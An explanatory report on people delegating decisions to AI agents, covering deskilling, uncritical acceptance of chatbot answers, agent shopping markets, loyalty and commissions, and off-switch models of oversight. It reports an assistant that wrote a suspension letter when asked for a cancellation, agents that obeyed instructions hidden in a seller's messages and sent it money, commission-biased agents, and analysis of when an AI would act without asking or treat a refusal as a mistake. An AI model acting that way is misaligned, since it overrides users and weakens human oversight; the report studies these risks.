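People who never learned a skill have nothing to recover. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment in which students reviewed one another's work with help from an AI. When the researchers removed the AI, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. People who delegate personal decisions may also fail to develop skill. A doctor performs hundreds of colonoscopies a year, but few people choose a career more than two or three times, so someone who delegates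 the first choice may have little practice before the next.

### Accepting answers unchecked

A user can also keep a skill but stop using it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from giving part of a problem to a tool, such as a calculator, while still thinking about the rest.

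Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, with 1,372 people, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question like this, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the third experiment, they also paid one group for correct answers and told its members after each question whether they were right.

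| Share of correct answers | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They would sometimes have given the same wrong answer anyway, so the 80% overstates how often the chatbot misled them. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

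Accepting an AI's answers unchecked can still be a good policy. If the AI in the first experiment was right with probability q, people with access to it would do better than people without it when

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) > 45.8,

which holds when q is above about 36%. This assumes that people would treat its answers the same way however often it was right. For the group with pay and feedback, who did better by themselves, the threshold is about 53%. A good chatbot easily beats both figures on puzzles like these. The danger is that people who don't check its answers will go on accepting them on subjects where it does much worse.

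People may also fail to check what an agent does for them. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants on an assistant that used earlier conversations to question what the user now wanted. In one version, the user asked for a cancellation letter and the assistant wrote one requesting a suspension instead. Three quarters of participants sent that letter, including 11 who said at the end that they still wanted to cancel. The others may have come to prefer a suspension, or may not have cared much about the difference. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent did what they had asked for.

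### Asking an AI what to do next

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people give up their own judgement in ordinary use, which puzzles and letters don't show. They used 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team had Claude models rate each conversation for three risks: that the AI would distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with its own, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values.

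Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word, sent them and came back for the next, sometimes more than a hundred times. A few users depended on Claude for almost everything and asked whether to shower or eat first, much as the earring in Scott Alexander's story came to direct its wearers' breakfasts. These users may already have been in crisis when they turned to Claude, so the conversations don't show that it made them dependent.

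These ratings measure risk, and the researchers could confirm harm only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, because people who regret a message may not return to tell Claude. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

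Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, ratings tended to be poor when users appeared to have acted on the answers. As with flattery, a rating given straight after an answer does not reliably show whether the user will be glad of the answer later.

### Choosing the same things

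An agent that predicts each of a user's choices as accurately as possible can still make the user's life less varied. Suppose someone wants Italian food on 60% of evenings and Thai food on 40%, with no pattern an agent could learn. The agent will be right most often, on 60% of evenings, if it orders Italian every time. If it ordered Italian on a random 60% of evenings and Thai on the rest, it would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. So over 30 evenings, the most accurate agent orders 30 Italian meals, while the user would have chosen about 18 Italian and 12 Thai. If the agent then learns from those orders, it will infer that the user eats only Italian.

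Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested for this with data from 1,000 American Facebook users. They repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that a user already followed, such as Beyoncé and "Grilling Out", and asked it to pick one. They did this with a generic agent, which had no information about the user, and a personalised agent, which had the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

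That comparison is imperfect because a person who had to choose between the two pages might also favour the more popular one. So in a second study, 348 people chose for themselves from 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and agents chose the same number of items for them. The personalised agents worked from a summary of each person's ChatGPT history. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

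| Agent's choices compared with | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Random picks from pages the user followed** | | |
| How unusual the choices were | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Variety in the personalities of pages' followers | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| **People's own films, books and podcasts** | | |
| How unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | +0.29 | no clear difference |
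| Variety in the content of the items | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose more popular things than people did in both studies, by a very large margin in the second. The personalised agent reduced at least one kind of variety in both, but its choices in the second study were more unusual than people's own. The results therefore don't show that AI agents simply make everyone alike. An agent that knows little about its users may push them towards the same popular films, while one that knows them well may keep each user within a narrower range.

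People who made unusual choices were also generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their personalised agents, unless the agent had seen their earlier choices of the same kind. The studies cover only matters of taste, and someone who watches more popular films may enjoy them just as much. A similar pull towards the usual choice would matter more for decisions about careers or where to live.

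### Skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without much harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Buijsman and colleagues make a similar point about a programmer who now writes worse code alone but better code with an AI. Delegation also saves time and attention that users can spend on decisions they care about more, though they may not spend it well. In the experiment in which regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants, they spent more time with other people.

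These replies are convincing when the user can tell that the tool has failed. A sailor whose GPS fails may be unable to navigate by the stars, but will still notice a blank screen or an unexpected coastline. AI systems often fail without such signs, and a bad financial plan can read as well as a good one. A user needs some judgement about money to notice that an agent has started to handle it badly, and they may have lost that judgement by delegating.

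Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions a year for a user, and an update raises the number of bad ones from 10 to 30. Users who can recognise half of the bad decisions notice 5 before the update and 15 after it, so they have good reason to start making the decisions themselves again. Users who can recognise only one in ten notice 1 before the update and 3 after it, and may attribute the difference to chance. The commenter who planned to take off Alexander's earring after an implausible order would also have needed enough judgement to recognise that an order was implausible.

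Users may not realise that their judgement has changed. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. The participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's, but only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't.

Users with poor judgement can still rely on outside checks, such as comparing energy bills or asking a friend or a second AI to look over a pension plan. These checks are less useful for a question like whether to leave a partner, because the answer depends on what the user values, which other people can't look up.

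### Designs that preserve judgement

In tests, the common technical methods for explaining an AI's answers have not made people better at rejecting wrong ones, according to Buijsman and colleagues. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments also gave a short reason for each wrong answer, and most people who consulted it still accepted the answer. As a remedy, Buijsman and colleagues instead prefer warnings, for example when a user's case is very different from the AI's training data. They expect warnings to help people decide when to think harder, but acknowledge that evidence for this is still lacking.

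Another approach is to have the person and the AI work separately. In a breast screening study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, one radiologist and one AI each read every scan independently, and together they found more cancers than the usual two radiologists. A user could similarly write down their own choice before looking at the AI's. But the study didn't measure whether radiologists kept their skills, and a user who works through every decision saves no effort.

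There is better evidence for pay and immediate feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, they raised the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Even so, people in this group did much worse when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. The experiment introduced pay and feedback together, so it can't show which of them helped. Few personal decisions come with either. People who accept a job, for example, don't immediately learn whether it was the right one.

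Matz and colleagues suggest a control that lets users set how far an agent should explore, to keep choices varied. They haven't tested it, but they found that agents narrowed people's choices less when the agents picked a whole set of items at once instead of one at a time. An agent that plans a month of dinners together can include Thai meals that it would leave out if it chose each dinner separately.

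Users could also make some decisions without AI to stay in practice. The Polish doctors were in effect doing this, because their centres switched the AI off on some days, but on those days they found fewer adenomas than they had before AI was introduced. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for a whole phase and showed no clear decline. Longer breaks from AI may therefore protect skills better than occasional days without it, but no trial has compared the two.

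## What pushes people and institutions to delegate?

A user may decide that a choice is worth making personally, then find that doing so puts them at too great a disadvantage against people who use agents. Suppose two people want to rent a flat in the same crowded city. One has an agent that answers new listings within seconds, and the other reads the listings after work. The second may judge flats well but will mostly see the ones that are left.

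### A delegation game

Suppose that a person who delegates takes 3 points from a rival who doesn't, and that each person values deciding for themselves at 1 point. Someone who delegates alone gains 3, gives up 1 and ends with 2. If both delegate, neither gets ahead and each loses 1. The table gives the user's result first and the rival's second.

| | Rival decides personally | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
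| **User decides personally** | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| **User delegates** | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If the rival decides personally, the user gets 2 by delegating and 0 by not delegating. If the rival delegates, the user gets −1 by delegating and −3 by not delegating. Delegating is therefore better by 2 whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both delegate and each gets −1, although each would get 0 if neither delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The break-even rule doesn't prevent this outcome, because anyone who applies it correctly will delegate.

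The two could agree not to use agents, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. The law can sometimes help. For example, the American BOTS Act of 2016 bans using software to get round a ticket site's purchase limits. Because a concert hall has a fixed number of seats, faster buying only changes who gets them.

Delegation often does create something, however. Let v be the value that an agent creates for its user without taking it from anyone, t what it takes from a rival who doesn't delegate, and c the value of deciding personally. Each person gains by delegating, whatever the other does, if v + t is greater than c. When both delegate, each gets v − c. They are therefore trapped only if

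v < c < v + t.

In the game above, v is 0, c is 1 and t is 3. If agents also saved each user enough time to raise v to 2, both would delegate and each would be better off by 1.

Economists who are hopeful about agents expect v to be large. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, argues that agents could greatly reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and making contracts. Hardly anyone will spend an afternoon haggling over a $12 lamp, so the lamp stays in a cupboard even if someone nearby would like it. Two agents could arrange the sale for almost nothing. The paper also expects new problems, such as congestion when sending another offer or application costs nothing.

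Job applications already show both effects. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on a freelancing website. Before language models, a letter tailored to the job took effort, and employers favoured workers who sent one. A worker who has an AI write one gains an advantage as long as few others do. Once everybody does it, the letters no longer help employers tell applicants apart. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, without the information these letters used to provide, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

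### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which everyone delegated their trading to AI agents. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting their users again. Afterwards, the employees met and exchanged the goods.

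The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. They sold things like a snowboard, a folding bike and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Many of these sales probably wouldn't have happened if the owners had had to arrange them themselves. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. He would surely have caught the mistake if he had been able to approve the purchase.

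That was one of four versions of the market that Anthropic ran in parallel, using the same people and interviews. In the real version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know this.

| | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
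| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a seven-point scale | 0.22 higher, possibly by chance |

The average price was about $20 and the median $12, so two or three dollars is a sizeable difference. In one case, the same seller's broken bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when a Haiku agent handled the sale and $65 when an Opus agent did. But people with the weaker model did not rate their deals as less fair. Among 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

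Users also couldn't make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set, and buyers who did it didn't pay less.

If the seller switches from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68, and if the buyer then switches too, it falls by $2.45. The seller ends up only 23 cents better off, and both may now be paying for a more expensive model. People may therefore be drawn into buying better agents just as they were drawn into delegating. Better agents might create value by finding more trades, but some of the extra deals Opus users made may have been ones that Haiku users missed out on.

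This market was friendly because the volunteers worked for the company that made both models, traded with colleagues, and used money the company had provided. Companies selling to strangers would have more reason to exploit a weak agent, and the sums could be much larger than the price of a second-hand bike. Anthropic also cautions that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates overstate how well they bargained.

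### AI shopping in late 2026

Outside such experiments, people often use AI to look for products but seldom let it buy them. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times report summarised in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) puts agents' share of transactions at less than 1%.

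The number of agent orders is growing quickly from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers orders at merchants that use Forter's services, reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. Meta's Muse, which came out only in September, accounted for 53% of agent orders in the last week of November. Stripe's head of economic research told the Times that people who try agents seem to come back.

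Asking AI for shopping advice is far more common than letting it buy. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI services to American retail sites rose 91% in a year. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of American shoppers plan to use AI over the holiday weekend. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) describes research that found a similar divide in Europe.

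People may hesitate to delegate shopping partly because a mistake at the checkout costs money and it is unclear who will refund it. TechCrunch reported in November 2026 that more banks were telling customers who use agents that they are on their own, even if someone hacks the agent. Many people also like shopping. The delegation game puts little pressure on ordinary shoppers, because when a stranger's agent buys a jumper, there are plenty left for everyone else. It would put more pressure on people looking for flats, cheap flights or doctor's appointments.

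Some shops also limit what agents can do. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, reports that Amazon banned Meta's Muse, while Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, welcomed it. Two PYMNTS articles, *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) and *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026), describe several positions in between.

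| Company | Policy in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |
| Walmart | Lets customers find deals with Muse; if they choose a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket |
| Tapestry | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout |
| Amazon | Blocks outside agents while building its own |

Amazon said it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, for security, privacy and transparency reasons. But Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. These blocks reduce the agents' reach considerably, since PYMNTS found that 59.7% of people's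 most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website.

Amazon has also tried to keep agents out through the courts. In March 2026, a federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order on August 4. The main question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses the site, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking laws it had relied on. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)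 reports that the court left this ruling in place in September.

The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that courts might treat an agent differently if it has more autonomy or contacts a shop's servers directly, and that claims for breach of contract remain possible. The ruling also does not require Amazon to let agents in, and it may increase the risk for users. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity is not responsible. The judges noted that Amazon can still set rules for its customers through its terms of service, so a person who sends an agent to a shop that forbids agents may be the one breaking the rules.

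### Employers and insurers

Employers may require people to delegate, whether or not a rival does. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. Teams that wanted to hire someone would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on people who want to work without AI, though it doesn't require anyone to accept a particular answer an AI gives.

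Targets can put even more pressure on staff to follow an algorithm. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that manages care for elderly Americans after they leave hospital. An algorithm predicted how long each patient would need rehabilitation, and managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of its predictions, and later within 1%. Staff who gave one patient extra days had to shorten other patients' stays or miss the target. They officially made the decisions, but the target made it hard to disagree with the algorithm often. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care and does not determine coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge allowed patients' families to pursue a claim that the insurer had broken its contract, since its policies said that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions.

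Insurers can also charge people more for making decisions themselves. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would roughly halve its rate per mile for Tesla owners while the car's self-driving software was on. If the software really causes fewer crashes, charging more for manual driving is reasonable, because crashes also hurt other people. But people who can't afford the higher rate have less choice about whether to drive themselves.

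Other insurers are discouraging the use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A small business whose policy contains one would have to pay if its chatbot gave a customer harmful advice. Insurers have very little data on what a chatbot's mistakes cost, so they may become more willing to cover AI, or even require its use, as they learn more.

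### Could the law require doctors to follow the machine?

Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law could eventually force doctors to delegate. A doctor who harms a patient is liable if their care fell below the standard of the profession. They argue that this standard will require doctors to use machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than their own. For a while, doctors and machines may do best working together, because they make different mistakes. But if the machines keep improving, a doctor who overrules one will be wrong more often than right, and hospitals will have legal and financial reasons to let the machine diagnose alone.

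Froomkin and his colleagues think this could eventually make diagnosis worse. Doctors would lose the ability to check the machines, and new systems would learn from records full of older systems' diagnoses. An error that entered those records might stay there. They therefore propose changing the standard of care so that it requires doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis. (A later section covers legal duties of human review.)

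The *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 is a precedent for the first part of their argument. Two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The owners argued that most tugs had no radio, but the judge, Learned Hand, held them responsible because a whole industry might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts usually judge doctors, however, by what other competent doctors do, which protects those who follow common practice. A model that does well in tests may also do much worse in practice, as happened in Bean and colleagues' study. No American court appears to have held a doctor liable merely for failing to consult an AI.

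Doctors may feel pressure to defer to AI before any court rules on the issue, because they have to guess what a jury would think. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed it, and 73% when the AI had found it.

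Suppose those last two figures applied to every kind of mistake, and a radiologist is 55% sure that the AI is wrong about a scan. Overruling the AI would be a mistake 45% of the time, so the chance of both a mistake and an unfavourable jury would be 0.45 × 0.73 = 33%. Following the AI would be a mistake 55% of the time, but the same risk would be 0.55 × 0.50 = 28%. The radiologist would be legally safer giving the answer they think is probably wrong. Real cases are more complicated, since patients rarely sue over a false alarm. Bernstein and colleagues also found that people judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the AI raised false alarms, so lawyers may be able to reduce the effect.

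The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, requires lawyers to understand AI tools and check their output. It adds that lawyers may eventually have to use such tools to do some tasks competently. A professional could then break the rules by trusting an AI too much or by refusing to use one. Guarding against both mistakes is sensible while both are common, but busy professionals will find it easier to prove that they used the AI than that they thought hard about its answer.

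### Whom does the agent serve?

In the delegation game, each agent works only for its user, but real agents come from companies that need to make money. Muse is free, and Landymore reports that Meta is counting on fees from Muse's purchases to offset the cost of running it. If a company earns money from an agent only when the agent buys something, it has no financial reason to have the agent tell a user that their old coat is fine.

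Small commissions can change an agent's choices without the user noticing. Suppose one hotel is worth 60 points to a user and another is worth 58, but the second pays the agent's maker $20 more in commission. If the maker values each dollar of commission at more than 0.1 points of the user's welfare, the agent will book the second hotel. The user loses only 2 points and has a pleasant stay. Over ten million such bookings, the maker earns an extra $200 million.

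In Forter's data, agents' orders average $218, compared with $98 for purchases people make directly. Agents may encourage people to spend more, or people may use them mainly for complicated or expensive purchases such as travel, where the average is $509. Sales data alone can't separate the two explanations.

Charles Schwab advertised a "robo-adviser", a program that invests clients' money for them, as having no advisory fee. The program kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab lent out at a profit. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Schwab hadn't told clients that, by its own analysis, this would leave them worse off under most market conditions. Schwab agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. The program did what its designers intended, and a client looking at a sensible mix of investments could hardly have guessed that the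 amount of cash suited Schwab.

The incentives are harder to identify when one feature benefits both the user and the company. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on each sale but that product results were not sponsored. It also said that it considers whether merchants support the new checkout when ranking those that sell the same product. Buying without leaving the chat is convenient for users and earns OpenAI the fee. Someone who sees only the ranking can't tell how much weight convenience received.

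Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to any shop from agents that a platform lends to its visitors. Amazon's policy of blocking outside agents while building its own would leave its customers with only Amazon's agent. A shop's own agent may have better information about the stock, but the shop has little reason to let it mention that another shop is cheaper. Platforms have favoured their own services before. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service above competitors' in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

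Amazon raised a similar concern against Perplexity, arguing that its assistant might not choose the best price or product for the user. According to Cooley, the judges thought Amazon's evidence of this harm was comparatively weak and abstract. The concern may still be reasonable, but Amazon has an interest in raising it because it wants customers to use its own agent.

### Bias that nobody paid for

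Agents can serve sellers even when no seller pays them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and let several companies' models buy from it. They randomly changed products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to see how each affected the agents' choices. All the models favoured the top row of the page, but they differed in which columns they preferred. They avoided products labelled "sponsored" and favoured those the platform endorsed. When another AI made small changes to a product's description to appeal to the agents, some products gained a substantial share of sales, although the products themselves had not changed.

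Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents to order meals and home repairs. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when search results were ideal, but did much worse with more realistic search and more options. All of them accepted the first offer too readily, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better product. Some also followed instructions that a dishonest business had hidden in its messages, and sent it their customers' money.

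The models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones may have lost some of these habits. Sellers will still have an incentive to look for new weaknesses, because they can exploit a weakness in a popular agent with all of its users at once. Human shoppers also tend to favour the top of the page, but they don't all have exactly the same weakness.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, trustees and estate agents generally have a legal duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the client and not take secret payments from the other side. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a similar duty for companies that hold people's data in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued that developers should design AI systems to be loyal to their users and disclose any conflicts of interest. Since the Ninth Circuit regards an assistant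 as a tool, any legal duty would have to fall on the company behind it. A loyal hotel agent would have to book the hotel worth 60 to the user, whatever commission the other one paid.

American investment advisers, including those that use software, already owe such a duty, and the Schwab case suggests that it can work. But the regulator in that case had Schwab's internal analysis. A language model trained on past bookings might learn to favour profitable hotels without anyone having written down a plan. Regulators could test for this with Allouah's method, by sending an agent thousands of identical requests, changing which hotel pays the commission, and checking whether the agent books that hotel more often.

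Lina Khan and David Pozen raise a deeper objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), which is about social media companies that profit from advertising and whose directors already have duties to shareholders. They doubt that a company can be loyal to users if its business depends on exploiting their attention. They also fear that a vague duty of loyalty would make such companies look trustworthy and head off stronger measures, such as breaking them up. Their argument applies well to an AI agent funded by advertising, but less well to one funded by subscriptions, since its maker can make money by serving users.

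A ban on commissions would also have drawbacks. Britain banned them for most investment advice from the end of 2012, and clients now pay their advisers directly. According to the government and regulator's Financial Advice Market Review (2016), the share of advice firms that wanted clients to have more than £100,000 rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. A similar rule for AI agents might leave people who can't pay with a weaker model or none, and Project Deal suggests that those with the weaker model would get worse prices without noticing. The loss would be smaller than in Britain if good agents become cheap to run, because an AI doesn't need to spend an hour with each client.

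Requiring companies to disclose commissions can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who earned more if they guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave even higher figures, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised allowed for some of the exaggeration but not enough, and did worse than those who weren't told about the incentive. An AI might not react to disclosure as these advisers did, but its users probably still wouldn't know how far to discount its advice.

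A duty of loyalty that covers only payments and self-dealing would be easier to enforce than one that also covers which of a user's preferences the agent follows. A court can tell whether a company took a secret commission far more easily than whether its agent gave proper weight to what the user would want on reflection. The narrower duty would also give companies less of an excuse for paternalism.

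Even a perfectly loyal agent would not free its user from the delegation game. To serve its user best, it would take 3 from a rival who has no agent, and the rival would then need one too. Where agents mostly compete for a fixed number of flats or concert seats, people would also need rules that bind everyone, such as a lottery for the seats or a week in which anyone can apply for a flat before the landlord chooses.

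## Does human oversight still help when the AI is the better chooser?

A user who has delegated decisions to an agent, by choice or because everyone else had one, can usually still check what it does and stop it. This oversight looks harder to justify as agents improve. If an agent gets more yes-or-no decisions right than its user does, most of the user's objections will make things worse. Oversight can still be worthwhile if the few good objections prevent much larger losses than the bad ones cause, or if the agent pursues the wrong goal very effectively.

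### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that is considering an action on a human's behalf. The AI aims only at what is good for the human, but is unsure how good the action would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

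Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A human who always knew which case it was would block every bad action, so asking would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A human who gives the wrong answer at a rate e will block some good actions and let some bad ones through. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

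which is more than 2 as long as e is below 40%. The table shows what happens if the AI is more confident, and if a mistake would cost more.

| Chance the action is good | Value if bad | Acting at once | Asking first | Asking is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −10 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 95% | −10 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 5% |
| 95% | −100 | 4.5 | 9.5 − 14.5e | 34% |

When a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, an AI that expects an action to be good should ask the human only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. The case for asking therefore weakens as the AI grows more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But if a mistake would be very harmful, it's worth asking even a human who is wrong a third of the time.

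Developers could keep an AI asking for approval by making it less certain of what people want than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an AI passes up actions that would have helped, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They conclude that an AI will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

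### What each side knows

These calculations treat the human's error rate as fixed, but it depends on what the human can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

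| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The AI can raise the average to 1.75 by running the older code without asking, since that code can't do much harm, and asking only about the newer code. So always asking can be a mistake even when the user reasons perfectly.

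Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without loss. In this example, the AI only has to mention which version the code is for. The user can then approve exactly the two good combinations, which is worth 2, twice as much as when the AI asks for permission to delete the files without mentioning the version. A user and an agent choosing a flat have far more to tell each other, and neither can pass on all of it.

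### When the AI's confidence is misplaced

The 95% in the off-switch example is the AI's own estimate, and an AI with a high enough estimate will stop asking even a very reliable human. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that may book a hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. The gain is small because there is only a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel, and she would then lose only 5 on average. If her answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant expects a better result from booking without asking.

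This is harmless for a hotel if the assistant's estimate is sensible. But the off-switch game was appealing because developers wouldn't have to specify people's values correctly in advance, since an AI that was unsure of them would defer. Neth points out that developers would instead have to give the AI the right initial beliefs about those values, which is presumably just as hard. An AI with strange initial beliefs may interpret a sincere refusal as a mistake.

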